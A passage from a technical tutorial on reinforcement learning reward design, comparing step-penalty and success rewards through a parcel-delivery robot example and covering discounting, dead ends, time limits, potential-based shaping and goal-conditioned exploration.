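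In the parcel task, value iteration from estimates of 0 gives −1 for every undelivered pair after one sweep and −2 or −1 after two, depending on the distance to delivery. The starting pair reaches its correct value of −6 on the sixth sweep, and all pairs are correct after eight. Starting from −100 also takes eight sweeps, because the correct values spread outwards from the goal. With initial estimates of +100, the starting pair needs 106 sweeps, because wandering appears better than delivering and each sweep lowers the estimates that are too high by only 1.

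With discounting, each sweep would multiply the largest error by at most γ. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove a similar result without discounting when all policies are proper and errors are suitably weighted by state. *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) explains that convergence is then geometric, so the error falls at least as fast as some fixed fraction raised to the number of sweeps. This can fail if some policies are improper. In an example by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, an agent can wait at a cost of 1 or go to the destination at a cost of 2. Value iteration replaces an estimate x with min(1 + x, 2), so estimates of −10 and −20 become −9 and −19, which are still 10 apart.

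Policy iteration is another way to find an optimal policy. It computes a policy's costs, switches to a better action in each state that has one, and repeats. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis start it from a proper policy, because an improper one has infinite costs. Each new policy is also proper, and with finitely many actions the procedure ends at an optimal one.

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can use Q-learning. Most earlier proofs that Q-learning converges on these problems assumed that its estimates stay bounded, or made another assumption that implies this. *On Boundedness of Q-Learning Iterates for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* proves that the estimates stay bounded with probability 1.

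### Steps with different costs

The costs don't have to be equal. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Sotirchos, Ajanović and Kober, 2026) defines goal problems with a separate cost for each state-action pair. If carrying a heavy parcel makes each step cost 2 instead of 1, the robot's two steps without the parcel and four steps with it cost 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. The return then measures energy or money rather than time.

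Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also allow some negative costs, which act as rewards along the way. When moves never fail, every loop that avoids the destination must have a positive total cost. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 0.5 whenever it enters cell 1 and every other step has a cost of 1. A round trip from cell 1 to cell 2 and back has a total cost of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so each extra loop lowers the robot's return. The six-step delivery enters cell 1 twice, has a total cost of 4 − 1 = 3 and remains optimal. If the reward for entering cell 1 were 1.5 instead, every round trip would give a net reward of 0.5, and the robot could increase its return without limit by never delivering.

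### Negative dynamic programming

The step-penalty problem is a special case of negative dynamic programming, named after Strauch's *Negative dynamic programming* (1966). In such problems, rewards are undiscounted and never positive. The running total therefore never increases, so every policy has a well-defined value, which may be −∞.

Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, traces the following general results for nonnegative costs to Strauch's work. The optimal cost function is the pointwise smallest nonnegative solution of the Bellman equation. Value iteration from 0 converges to it if each state has finitely many actions. A stationary policy is optimal if and only if it always takes a best action according to the optimal costs.

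These results allow steps with zero cost, and then the Bellman equation can have many solutions. Suppose each of the robot's moves has cost 0 and delivering the parcel has cost 1. The lowest total cost is 0, achieved by never delivering, and the lowest among policies that deliver is 1. The Bellman equation holds whenever all eight undelivered pairs have the same value c, for any c between 0 and 1. In cell 3 with the parcel, the robot can deliver at cost 1 or move back to a pair with value c, so the equation is c = min(1, c), which holds. In every other undelivered pair it is c = c. Value iteration from 0 stays at 0, whereas value iteration from 5 ends at 1.

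Bertsekas removes the unwanted solutions by adding a small charge δ to every step before the destination. In the toll example, delivery from the start then costs 1 + 6δ, and never delivering has infinite cost. As δ shrinks towards 0, the optimal cost approaches 1, the lowest cost of any policy that delivers. Bertsekas proves that this holds in general, including for problems with infinitely many states. So even a very small δ makes an optimal agent reach the goal if it can, with little effect on which route it takes.

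Without such a penalty, problems that mix positive and negative costs can contain loops with zero or negative total cost. Bertsekas and Yu (2013) report in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* that the optimal costs may then not even solve the Bellman equation. A penalty of 1 per step excludes these cases because every loop before the goal has a positive cost.

### Comparison with the success reward

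If the goal ends the run, discounting makes the success reward almost interchangeable with a step penalty. A run that reaches the goal on step T has a discounted success return of γ^(T−1). Its discounted penalty return is

−(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = −(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

Since γ^T is γ times the success return, taking the average over a policy's runs gives

V(penalty) = −1/(1 − γ) + [γ/(1 − γ)] × V(success).

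The formula also covers runs that never reach the goal, with γ^T replaced by 0. The two constants are the same for every policy and the factor γ/(1 − γ) is positive, so all policies have the same ranking under both rewards. For the six-step delivery with γ = 0.9, the success value is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 and the penalty value is −10 + 9 × 0.59049 ≈ −4.686. If the delivering action has no penalty, the multiplier is 1/(1 − γ) = 10 instead of 9 and the penalty value is about −4.095, but the ranking is the same.

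The next table adds a robot that wastes two steps before delivering and one that never delivers.

| Behaviour | Success, γ = 0.9 | Penalty, γ = 0.9 | Success, undiscounted | Penalty, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver in 6 steps | 0.590 | −4.686 | 1 | −6 |
| Deliver in 8 steps | 0.478 | −5.695 | 1 | −8 |
| Never deliver | 0 | −10 | 0 | −∞ |

Without discounting, the success value is the probability of ever reaching the goal, and the penalty value is minus the expected time to reach it. If a robot on an endless row of cells tosses a fair coin to choose each move, it is certain to reach a goal in the next cell eventually, but the expected number of steps is infinite, so the success value is 1 and the penalty value is −∞. For this reason, Bertsekas's definition of a proper policy for infinitely many states requires the expected number of steps to be finite.

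Planning with an undiscounted success reward is also harder. The true value of every undelivered pair is 1, because the robot can always deliver eventually. When the robot is in cell 2 with the parcel, moving left is therefore as good as moving towards the door, so it could choose a best action at every step and never deliver. The Bellman equation doesn't determine the values either. It would still hold if all undelivered pairs had a value of 5, because the robot could move from each of them to another pair worth 5. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use a three-state example with the same structure to show that their results can fail when an improper policy has finite cost. With a penalty of 1 per step, no such constant can solve the equation, because it would have to satisfy c = c − 1.

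Discounting restores the unique solution for the success reward, but it also changes the objective. With either discounted reward, the agent maximizes E[γ^T], which isn't the same as minimizing E[T]. Suppose one route always takes 5 steps and another takes either 1 step or 11 with equal probability. The first is faster on average (5 steps versus 6), but with γ = 0.9, E[γ^T] is 0.590 for the first and (0.9 + 0.314)/2 ≈ 0.607 for the second, so the agent prefers the second. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, explain that discounting makes an agent act as if it had a convex exponential utility function, which makes it optimistic under uncertainty. If there are traps, that optimism can lead the agent to take a route on which it may never reach the goal.

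We can also interpret γ^T as a probability. If every step, including the last, has a 10 per cent chance of cutting the run short, the robot completes its six-step delivery with probability 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531. Every policy's run eventually ends under this interpretation, so every policy is proper, which explains the faster convergence described earlier for discounted problems.

The ICLR blog post *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* extends this idea to any reward between 0 and 1. The construction adds an absorbing success state and an absorbing failure state. On each step, the process continues as before with probability γ, moves to success with probability (1 − γ)r, and moves to failure with probability (1 − γ)(1 − r), where r is the original reward. The probability of ending in success is 1 − γ times the original discounted return, so maximizing one also maximizes the other.

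Applying this to the step penalty means adding 1 to every reward, which gives 0 before delivery and 1 afterwards. The six-step robot can't enter the success state until it has delivered the parcel, and after that its run can only end in success. Its probability of success is therefore 0.531, the same as its chance of surviving six steps. A designer can restate any bounded, discounted reward as a goal this way, but the new goal state may be artificial. If an agent collects rewards for different things, "success" doesn't correspond to any single event in the original environment.

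Discounting also changes what the values mean. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) treats the values learned from a step penalty as the negative of the expected number of steps to the goal. This is exact only without discounting. With γ = 0.9, a goal 50 steps away has a value of about −9.95 and one 60 steps away has a value of about −9.98. The order is still correct, but an estimate would have to be very precise to distinguish them.

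### If the agent can leave the goal

The comparison so far assumes that the run ends at the goal or that the verdict is lasting. If the agent can leave the goal and the verdict is momentary, the reward at each later step depends on where the agent is. As the ICLR Blogposts article explains, the best behaviour is then to reach the goal and stay there as long as possible, whereas in a shortest-path problem it is to arrive as soon as possible.

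Consider a robot that can reach a marked spot on a slope in two steps or a marked spot on level ground in four. On the slope, it slides off at once and returns to the spot on every second step. On level ground, it can stay. If the run ends on arrival, a success reward with γ = 0.9 gives 0.9 for the slope and 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for the level spot, so the robot chooses the slope. If the run continues and the reward is 1 on each step that leaves the robot on a marked spot, the slope gives

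0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … ≈ 4.74,

while the level spot gives 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29. The robot now takes the longer route.

Replacing the rewards of 1 and 0 with 0 and −1 doesn't change this choice, because it subtracts 1 from the reward on every step and so lowers every policy's discounted value by 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The slope then has a value of −5.26 and the level spot −2.71. Without discounting, the total reward is finite only if the robot eventually stays on a marked spot. The total is −3 for the level spot, where the reward is 0 from the fourth step on, and −∞ for the slope. A step penalty therefore measures arrival time only if the designer makes the goal absorbing or uses a lasting verdict.

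Yang and Pajarinen explain the same difference by how a goal-conditioned value function is interpreted. Runs stop at the goal when the function represents a distance, but can continue when it represents a scaled probability of being at the goal in the future.

### The triangle inequality

Let d(x, y) be the smallest expected number of steps in which any policy can get from state x to state y, with d(x, x) = 0. For any three states,

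d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z).

To see why, suppose an agent in x follows the best policy for reaching y, then switches on arrival to the best policy for reaching z. By the Markov property, the way it reached y has no effect on what follows, so the second leg takes d(y, z) steps on average. The whole trip takes d(x, y) + d(y, z) steps on average, or fewer if the agent reaches z on the way to y and stops there. The best policy for reaching z can't be slower than this one. If either leg has an infinite expected time, the inequality still holds.

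On the row of cells, d(2, 4) = 2, d(2, 0) = 2 and d(0, 4) = 4, so the inequality is 2 ≤ 2 + 4. The right-hand side is also the length of the shortest delivery, because the robot must visit cell 0 to pick up the parcel. Fetching the parcel therefore adds 4 to the length of the trip. If the states are pairs of position and memory, the inequality becomes an equality for the trip from the start, through pick-up, to delivery, because every delivery passes through the pair in which the robot is in cell 0 with the parcel.

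These distances need not be symmetric. The robot can go from its starting pair to pick-up in two steps, but it can't return, because it can't put the parcel down before delivery. A quasimetric is a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality but need not be symmetric.

The inequality can fail for goal sets, because the agent might reach the set at a state far from its next destination. For example, the set containing cells 1 and 4 is one step from cell 0, and the distance from the set's nearest member to cell 4 is 0, because cell 4 is in the set. These distances add up to 1, but the trip from cell 0 to cell 4 takes 4 steps. The inequality holds if the second distance is measured from the member of the set farthest from cell 4, which gives 1 + 3 = 4.

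Discounted penalties also satisfy the inequality. Let M(x, y) be the highest achievable E[γ^T] for reaching y from x. Then the lowest discounted penalty is [1 − M(x, y)]/(1 − γ). Joining the two legs as before gives M(x, z) ≥ M(x, y)M(y, z). Because 1 − ab ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b) for any a and b between 0 and 1, the inequality for penalties follows.

The triangle inequality can fail if the action that reaches the goal gets zero reward, because a trip in two legs then includes two such actions. For example, the distance from cell 2 to cell 3 is 0, and so is the distance from cell 3 to cell 4, but the distance from cell 2 to cell 4 is 1. A designer who wants to treat values as distances should therefore give every action a negative reward, including the last, or add 1 to the distance between any two different states.

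A goal-conditioned policy that is still learning can also violate the triangle inequality. It might take one step from cell 2 to cell 3 when cell 3 is the goal, and one step from cell 3 to cell 4 when cell 4 is the goal, yet take ten steps from cell 2 to cell 4 when cell 4 is the goal. Joining the first two trips gives a two-step route, so the violation means the policy for the longer trip can improve. Some networks for learning many goals have the inequality built into their structure.

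## When the convention rewards the wrong behaviour

### Discounting and traps

Suppose the parcel robot works in a larger building, where it can carry the parcel to the door by a ramp or a staircase. The ramp takes 20 steps and never fails. The staircase takes 2 steps, but half the time the robot falls on the second step and lies at the bottom forever. The bottom of the stairs is a dead end, a state from which the robot can no longer achieve the goal.

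Both discounted rewards rank the routes by E[γ^T]. For γ = 0.9, the ramp gives 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122 and the staircase gives ½ × 0.9² = 0.405, so the robot takes the stairs. With the step penalty, the ramp has value −8.78 and the staircase −5.95. The routes tie when γ²⁰ = γ²/2, or γ ≈ 0.962, and above that the robot takes the ramp. Without discounting, the step penalty gives −20 for the ramp and −∞ for the staircase.

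A higher γ only moves the problem to longer routes. With γ = 0.99, the robot takes the 20-step ramp, but it would take the stairs if the ramp needed 71 steps or more.

Koenig and Liu (2000), in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, show that if some plan is certain to reach the goal, then a plan that maximizes the undiscounted step-penalty reward is also certain to reach it. Neither the discounted step penalty nor the discounted success reward has this property. Their examples are outdoor robots near steep slopes and indoor robots near staircases, for which reaching the goal matters more than travel time.

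The cause is the optimism that Koenig and Liu attribute to discounting. With γ = 0.9, arriving on step T is worth 0.9^T, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Arriving on step 20 instead of step 2 loses 0.81 − 0.12 = 0.69, and never arriving loses only another 0.12. A slow delivery is therefore almost as bad for this robot as no delivery, so it risks not delivering at all for a chance to deliver quickly.

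Koenig and Liu's remedy, the Selective State-Deletion Method, removes states so that a designer can keep using a standard planner. In the staircase example, the designer would delete the bottom of the stairs and any action that might lead there, leaving only the ramp. If every remaining state has a route that is certain to reach the goal, discounting can no longer make the planner prefer a policy that might get stuck, because that policy would have a success value of 0 in the states where it got stuck, while the certain route would have a positive value there. To choose the deletions, the designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are.

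Dropping the discount factor is simpler, but the planner must then handle infinite values. If value iteration starts from estimates of 0, the estimate for the bottom of the stairs falls by 1 on every sweep without converging. After k sweeps, the staircase has an estimated value of −1 − k/2, so a planner that stops before the 38th sweep still chooses the stairs over a ramp worth −20. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) shows that heuristic search from a known starting state can handle avoidable dead ends. Such a search updates only the states that its current best policy can reach. As a dead end's estimated value falls, the route to it eventually drops out of the policy. Some existing search programs keep updating the dead end and need a small change to make them halt.

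### Dead ends that no policy can rule out

Suppose the robot also has a 1 per cent chance of falling off the end of the ramp. Every route to the door then risks a dead end, so every policy has an undiscounted value of −∞, and the step penalty no longer distinguishes a 1 per cent risk from a 50 per cent risk.

One solution is to assign a finite penalty D to failure. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time but is very expensive. A scheduled flight is cheap, but the traveller may miss the connection. Missing the concert wastes only the price of the concert ticket, so the scheduled flight is the reasonable choice. If the concert ticket is worth 300, the fare is 200 and the chance of missing the connection is 30 per cent, the expected cost of taking the scheduled flight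 is 200 + 0.3 × 300 = 290.

However, applying the penalty D only in dead ends can make a state with some chance of success rank below a dead end. Suppose a state has a single action, which costs 10.1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and a dead end otherwise. With D = 100, the expected cost of this state is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, while a dead end costs only 100. Kolobov and colleagues show that raising D doesn't remove the paradox, because for any D one can choose an action cost that recreates it. They let the agent give up in any state at a cost of D. If the fare in the concert example rose to 250, the expected cost of flying would be 340, so the traveller would stay at home at a cost of 300.

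Giving up works like an extra action that leads to the goal with a penalty of D. The agent can then finish with certainty from every state, so the results of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis apply again. For the parcel robot, the expected penalty is 20 + 0.01D for the ramp and 2 + 0.5D for the staircase, so the robot takes the ramp if D is above about 36.7.

A finite penalty for failure affects the probability of success only indirectly. In another example from the same paper, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while another costs 3 and always reaches it. With a penalty of D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so an optimal planner may return either.

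When a failure is too bad to be assigned a finite cost, Kolobov and colleagues maximize the probability of success first and use cost only to break ties. Their example is climbing Mount Everest, where the climbers regard the cost of death as infinite. The method first computes P\*(s), the highest achievable probability of success from each state, and keeps only the actions that achieve it. It then minimizes the expected cost of successful runs, multiplying the probability of each transition from s to s′ by P\*(s′)/P\*(s) to get its probability on runs that succeed. For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with P\* = 0.9 or to one with P\* = 0.3. The chance of success is 0.6, and the probability that a successful run went to the first state is 0.5 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.75.

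In the Everest example, the criterion treats every run that doesn't reach the summit as equally bad, a weakness that Kolobov and colleagues don't discuss. It would rank an ascent with a 1 per cent chance of the summit and a 99 per cent chance of death above staying at home, which has no chance of the summit. Maximizing the chance of the summit is the same as minimizing the chance of death only if turning back is impossible.

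Kolobov and colleagues prove that the two criteria have the same optimal policies when D is above a threshold that depends on the problem. They know of no principled way to find the threshold, but they report that a large enough D is usually easy to guess. On 21 benchmark problems from planning competitions, D = 500 gave policies that were optimal under both criteria, and solving the finite-penalty version was at least ten times faster than solving the other.

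### Trading success against cost

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, object to always putting the probability of success first. In their example, someone on a river bank can walk 10,000 metres to a bridge and cross without risk, or walk less and swim, and risk being swept over a waterfall. Under that rule, the person walks to the bridge however small the risk of swimming is.

Their own criterion gives each run a utility u(C) that decreases with its total cost C, and adds a constant K if the run reaches the goal. Their tests use u(C) = e^(−0.1C). With a cost of 1 per step, this is 0.905^T, so the criterion equals the discounted success reward plus a bonus for success that doesn't shrink with time. If we use 0.9^T for the original staircase example, the ramp is worth 0.122 + K and the stairs 0.405 + 0.5K, so the robot takes the ramp if K exceeds about 0.57.

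The next table applies all three criteria to two policies from the paper. Policy A succeeds 90 per cent of the time at a cost of 1,000, and policy B succeeds 89 per cent of the time at a cost of 1. For the finite price, the table assumes that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones before the agent pays D. Under the utility criterion, a failed run keeps adding costs forever and has a utility of 0.

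| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B | A ranks higher if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost with price D for failure | 1,000 + 0.10D | 1 + 0.11D | D is above 99,900 |
| Success first, then cost | 0.90 | 0.89 | Always |
| Expected utility with bonus K for success | 0.90K | 0.81 + 0.89K | K is above about 81 |

If policy A cost 10,000 instead, D would have to be above 999,900. Freire and Delgado prove that no fixed D or discount factor ranks the more successful policy first in every problem. No fixed K does either, but the K required depends on the probabilities, not the costs. If u varies by at most 1, any K above 89 ranks A first, whatever A and B cost. For success rates of 90 and 89.9 per cent, any K above 899 is enough.

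If K is greater than the range of u, every successful run also has a higher utility than every failed one. If K equals the range, the best policy succeeds at least half the time in any problem where some policy is certain to succeed. That guarantee is weak, but in Freire and Delgado's simulated river, the success rate with K = 1 was above 96 per cent for all three current strengths they tried.

In the strongest current, their criterion achieved a lower success rate for a given cost than a finite price or discounting did. Freire and Delgado attribute this to risk aversion in u. This seems backwards, because e^(−0.1C) is a convex function of cost and, on Koenig and Liu's reading, makes an agent optimistic. The result improved when Freire and Delgado replaced 0.1 with smaller values, which corresponds to a discount factor closer to 1.

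This criterion requires the agent to keep track of its cost so far. That cost affects how much a further step matters, so it can change the best action in a state. The designer therefore has to add it to the state, as with the running totals that Xu and Mannor studied.

It would be a mistake to judge policies only by their successful runs, because this would reward an agent for failing whenever a run was going badly. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) studies the expected total reward given that the agent reaches the goal, which is useful for questions such as how long a program can run if it does finish. In one example, half of all runs reach the goal with a reward of r. On the other half, the agent can either finish at once with 0 or repeat an action that earns 1 half the time and fails otherwise. If r = 10, always finishing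 at once gives a conditional average of 5. Repeating the risky action until it fails gives 10, because failed runs are excluded from the average. The best policy does slightly better by taking the risky action 12 times and then finishing, so it must keep track of how many times it has taken the action.

### Runs that end without success

The original staircase had a safe ramp, and the undiscounted step penalty made the robot take it. This depends on the robot receiving −1 on every step after a fall. A reward equal to the verdict minus 1 gives that −1, since the verdict stays 0 after a fall. But many simulators stop the run when a robot falls, and a learner that sums the rewards of a finished run adds nothing after the last step. The robot then gets zero reward after a fall, just as it does after a delivery.

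| What follows a fall | Ramp | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| −1 on every later step | −20 | −∞ |
| Nothing | −20 | −2 |
| A single penalty of C, then nothing | −20 | −2 − C/2 |

In the second row, the robot would do as well by deliberately falling down the stairs as by delivering the parcel in 2 steps. With a penalty C for falling, it would choose the ramp again only if 2 + C/2 is greater than 20, which means C has to be above 36. A penalty of 25 would stop deliberate falls, because 2 + 25 is more than 20, but the robot would still gamble on the stairs, because 2 + 25/2 = 14.5 is less than 20. The required penalty also grows with the length of the safe route. If the ramp took 200 steps, C would have to be above 396.

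Early termination causes fewer problems with a success reward. A fall earns 0 and a delivery earns 1, so without discounting the staircase is worth 0.5 and the ramp 1. The effect of early termination depends on the sign of the rewards the agent gives up when the run ends. Any ending spares the agent further negative rewards, whereas positive rewards give it a reason to avoid every ending, including the goal.

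Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found both effects in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's recorded runs without a reward from the designer. In the methods they examined, a classifier estimates the probability D(s, a) that an action came from the expert rather than the agent, and the agent's reward increases with D. One common choice of reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, and another, log D, is never positive. With either choice, the reward after a run ends is zero.

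They illustrate the positive version with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent could instead go from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and only then to the goal. Kostrikov and colleagues assign rewards of about 0.3 to the step from state 1 to state 2, 0.477 to the step into the goal, and close to 0 to the step back, which the expert never takes. With γ = 0.99, the expert's run has a return of 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77. The run with the detour has a return of

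0.3 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.3 + 0.99³ × 0.477 ≈ 1.06.

The detour scores higher than the expert's run because it collects the first reward twice and delays the second only slightly. The expert's run would score higher only if the first reward were less than about 2 per cent of the second.

In some tasks, the same bias makes a method look better than it is. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the classifier's output at 0.5 for every action, so the agent received the same positive reward on every step and no information about the expert. The agent still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, because it collected more reward the longer it stayed upright. A good score on such a task therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned from the demonstrations.

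On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the positive reward had the opposite effect, and an agent given 600 human demonstrations failed completely. A reward that can take either sign doesn't solve the problem. Early in training, the classifier easily recognizes the agent's clumsy actions and gives them negative rewards, so the agent learns to end the run instead of imitating the expert.

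Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by learning a reward for the absorbing state that follows the end of a run. They add a marker to each state, 1 after the end and 0 before it, and include the absorbing states in both the expert's runs and the agent's. If the expert's runs end at the goal, the classifier can learn to treat being in the absorbing state as expert behaviour, and the agent receives reward for it. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks from the same kind of human demonstrations. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the method turns a finite task into an endless one and requires extra code around each environment to add the terminal states.

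### Time limits

Training runs often stop after a fixed number of steps so that the agent can start again from somewhere new. If the learner treats this cut-off as a terminal state and the limit is 30 steps, a robot stuck at the bottom of the stairs gets a return of −30 instead of −∞. The staircase then has an expected return of ½ × (−2) + ½ × (−30) = −16, which is higher than the ramp's −20. The ramp has the higher expected return only if the limit is above 38 steps.

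The cut-off also distorts the values of states unrelated to traps. In the row of five cells, the timer might stop the robot just after it has moved from cell 0 to cell 1 with the parcel. The robot is then 3 steps from delivery, so its position has a value of −3 and the move should count as −1 − 3 = −4. A learner that treats the cut-off as terminal records −1 instead. In runs where the timer stops later, the same move counts as −4, so the estimate drifts towards an average of the two, which is wrong in both cases.

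Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between limits that belong to the task and limits that exist only for training. For a training limit, they recommend bootstrapping, which means using the learner's own estimate for the state where the run stopped. After a step with reward r into state s′, the learner moves its estimate towards

- r, if the environment itself ended the run;
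- r + γv(s′), if the run continued or only the timer stopped it.

In one of their tests, an agent learned to cross a difficult grid with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps, partly by replaying stored steps. When it treated cut-offs as terminal, a larger store made learning much worse. With bootstrapping, it learned faster and the size of the store made almost no difference. In another test, a Hopper agent trained only on 200-step runs learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports clear gains from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for two simulated walkers that often reach the limit.

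 also reports clear gains from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for two simulated walkers that often reach the limit.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should know how much time is left, as with the robot that had to choose between a bridge and a jump. In an example by Pardo and colleagues, a driver one place from an exit should wait in a slow queue if two time steps are left, but risk overtaking if only one is left.

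The two remedies lead to different behaviour, so the designer has to decide which kind of limit applies. When Pardo and colleagues gave the Hopper agent a clock and a real limit of 300 steps, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. That is the best policy if the task ends at step 300, but it makes the agent fall if the task continues.

### Potentials left over at the end

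Potential-based shaping, with its extra reward of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), can change the optimal policy when runs end, as Grześ shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017). If a run stops in state s_N after N steps, the shaping terms in between cancel, and

shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The last term is the same for every run from a given start, so it can't affect the agent's choice. The term γ^N Φ(s_N) depends on where and when the run ends, and the agent can influence both.

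In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two terminal states from a state with potential 0. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it wrongly chooses the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. With γ = 0.9, the totals are 900 and 109.

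The solution is to set the potential to 0 in the state where a run stops. Leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, isn't enough, because the total shaping reward then depends on the potential of the state before the last one. Without discounting, giving every goal the same potential also works, since every run that reaches a goal then gains the same amount.

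Setting the potential to 0 only at the goal is not enough either. Suppose the designer of the staircase robot sets a crash penalty of 50, so that without discounting the ramp is worth −20 and the stairs −27. To guide the robot, the designer also sets the potential to 20 everywhere near the door, including the bottom of the stairs, and to 0 at the start and the door itself. Half of all attempts on the stairs now end with a leftover of 20. This raises the value of the stairs by 10 to −17, which is higher than the ramp's −20, so the robot takes the stairs.

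A time limit can have the same effect. In the earlier shaping example, the potential was 0.5 while the robot held the parcel, and with γ = 0.9 a robot that never delivered it gained nothing in the long run. If the run stops after 10 steps while the robot still holds the parcel, the robot keeps 0.9¹⁰ × 0.5 ≈ 0.17. Grześ therefore also sets the potential to 0 where a run is cut off, but only for that run, so the same state can keep its usual potential in others.

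This rule assumes that the learner counts no reward after the cut-off. A learner that bootstraps should keep the usual potential at the cut-off state. Its estimate for a state in the shaped task is the original value minus Φ, so the potential in the final shaping reward cancels with the one in the estimate. Setting the potential to 0 only in the shaping reward would introduce an error.

### A test for the designer

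Before training, a designer can list every event that ends a run and ask of each one whether the goal function returns 1 at that point. Zero from then on is correct only if it does. For the parcel robot, without discounting, the list might look like this:

| Event | Goal achieved? | What the learner should count afterwards | Potential at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot delivers the parcel | Yes | 0 | 0 |
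| The robot falls on the stairs | No | A penalty above 36 | 0 |
| The training timer runs out | Not yet | The estimated value of the current state | Unchanged |
| The building closes for the night | No | A penalty for failure, with the remaining time in the state | 0 |

The last row needs its own penalty because delivering on the final step before closing and failing to deliver both earn −1 on every step of the day. The designer should then calculate the returns of the slowest acceptable route and the most tempting shortcut, using the learner's actual discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a reward of −1 forever after a fall equals a single penalty of 10 on the next step, but the robot takes the ramp only if that penalty is above about 17.

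## Learning many goals from step-penalty rewards

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to find the goal at least once before it can learn the way there. The choice of reward affects how long this search takes, even among rewards with the same optimal policies.

Suppose the parcel robot uses Q-learning on pairs of position and automaton state. All its estimates start at 0, and it moves right whenever the two directions are tied. With the success reward, it walks to cell 4 without the parcel and pushes against the end of the row forever. Every reward it receives is 0, so the estimates stay at 0 and the directions stay tied.

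With a reward of −1 per step, no discounting and a learning rate of 1, the robot's first push against the end of the row lowers the estimate for moving right in cell 4 to −1. The estimate for moving left is still 0, so the robot turns back. It picks up the parcel on step 14 and delivers it on step 18.

An estimate of 0 is optimistic here, because the true value of every action is −1 or lower. Each time the robot repeats an action without getting closer to delivery, the estimate for that action tends to fall. Untried actions keep their estimate of 0, so the robot eventually tries them.

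Earlier researchers had concluded that an agent without prior knowledge often needs exponentially many steps to reach a goal unless the designer augments the learning method. *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) proves that a simple change to the task representation or to the initial estimates prevents this in deterministic environments. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) identifies the change in representation as a penalty for every action.

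A corridor of 20 cells shows how large the difference can be. From the first cell, the agent can only move forward. In each of the other 19, one button moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. With the success reward, an agent that breaks ties at random has to press the correct button 19 times in a row to reach the goal, which takes about 1.57 million steps on average.

With the step penalty, the agent needs at most 609 steps to reach the goal. Let U(s) be the highest estimate in cell s. A step from s to s′ replaces an estimate equal to U(s) with −1 + U(s′), so the sum of all estimates changes by −1 + U(s′) − U(s). The highest estimate in the agent's current cell changes by U(s′) − U(s). The sum minus this highest estimate starts at 0 and falls by exactly 1 on every step. No estimate can fall below its true value, and the true values in this corridor add up to −609, which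 limits the agent to 609 steps.

In general, n states allow at most n² different actions, and no action has a true value below −n if the agent can always reach the goal. This suggests a limit of about n³ steps, the worst-case growth rate that Koenig and Simmons report in *Exploration with and without a Map*. They also show that no method has a better worst-case growth rate if the agent starts without knowing what the actions do. A method that stores a map can still be much faster in particular environments. In one example with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps, while a version that uses a map to take the shortest known path to the next untried action needs at most 3,974.

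If rewards are discounted, the advantage of the step penalty comes entirely from the starting estimates. With γ = 0.9, a step-penalty value equals −10 plus 9 times the success value, so an estimate of 0 under the success reward corresponds to −10 under the penalty, the value of never delivering. A designer can get the same kind of exploration from the success reward by starting its estimates at 1. Starting the step-penalty estimates at −20 would discourage exploration, because an action's estimate would rise to −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19 after one try, and the robot would then prefer it to untried actions.

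### One policy for many goals

A table that works for cell 4 is no help when the robot has to go to cell 3. Goal-conditioned learning, which goes back at least to work by Kaelbling in 1993, trains one policy for a whole space of goals. A map φ takes each state to the goal it achieves. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ACDC*, use a common form of the reward for robot arms:

r = 0 if ‖φ(s′) − g‖ ≤ ε, and −1 otherwise.

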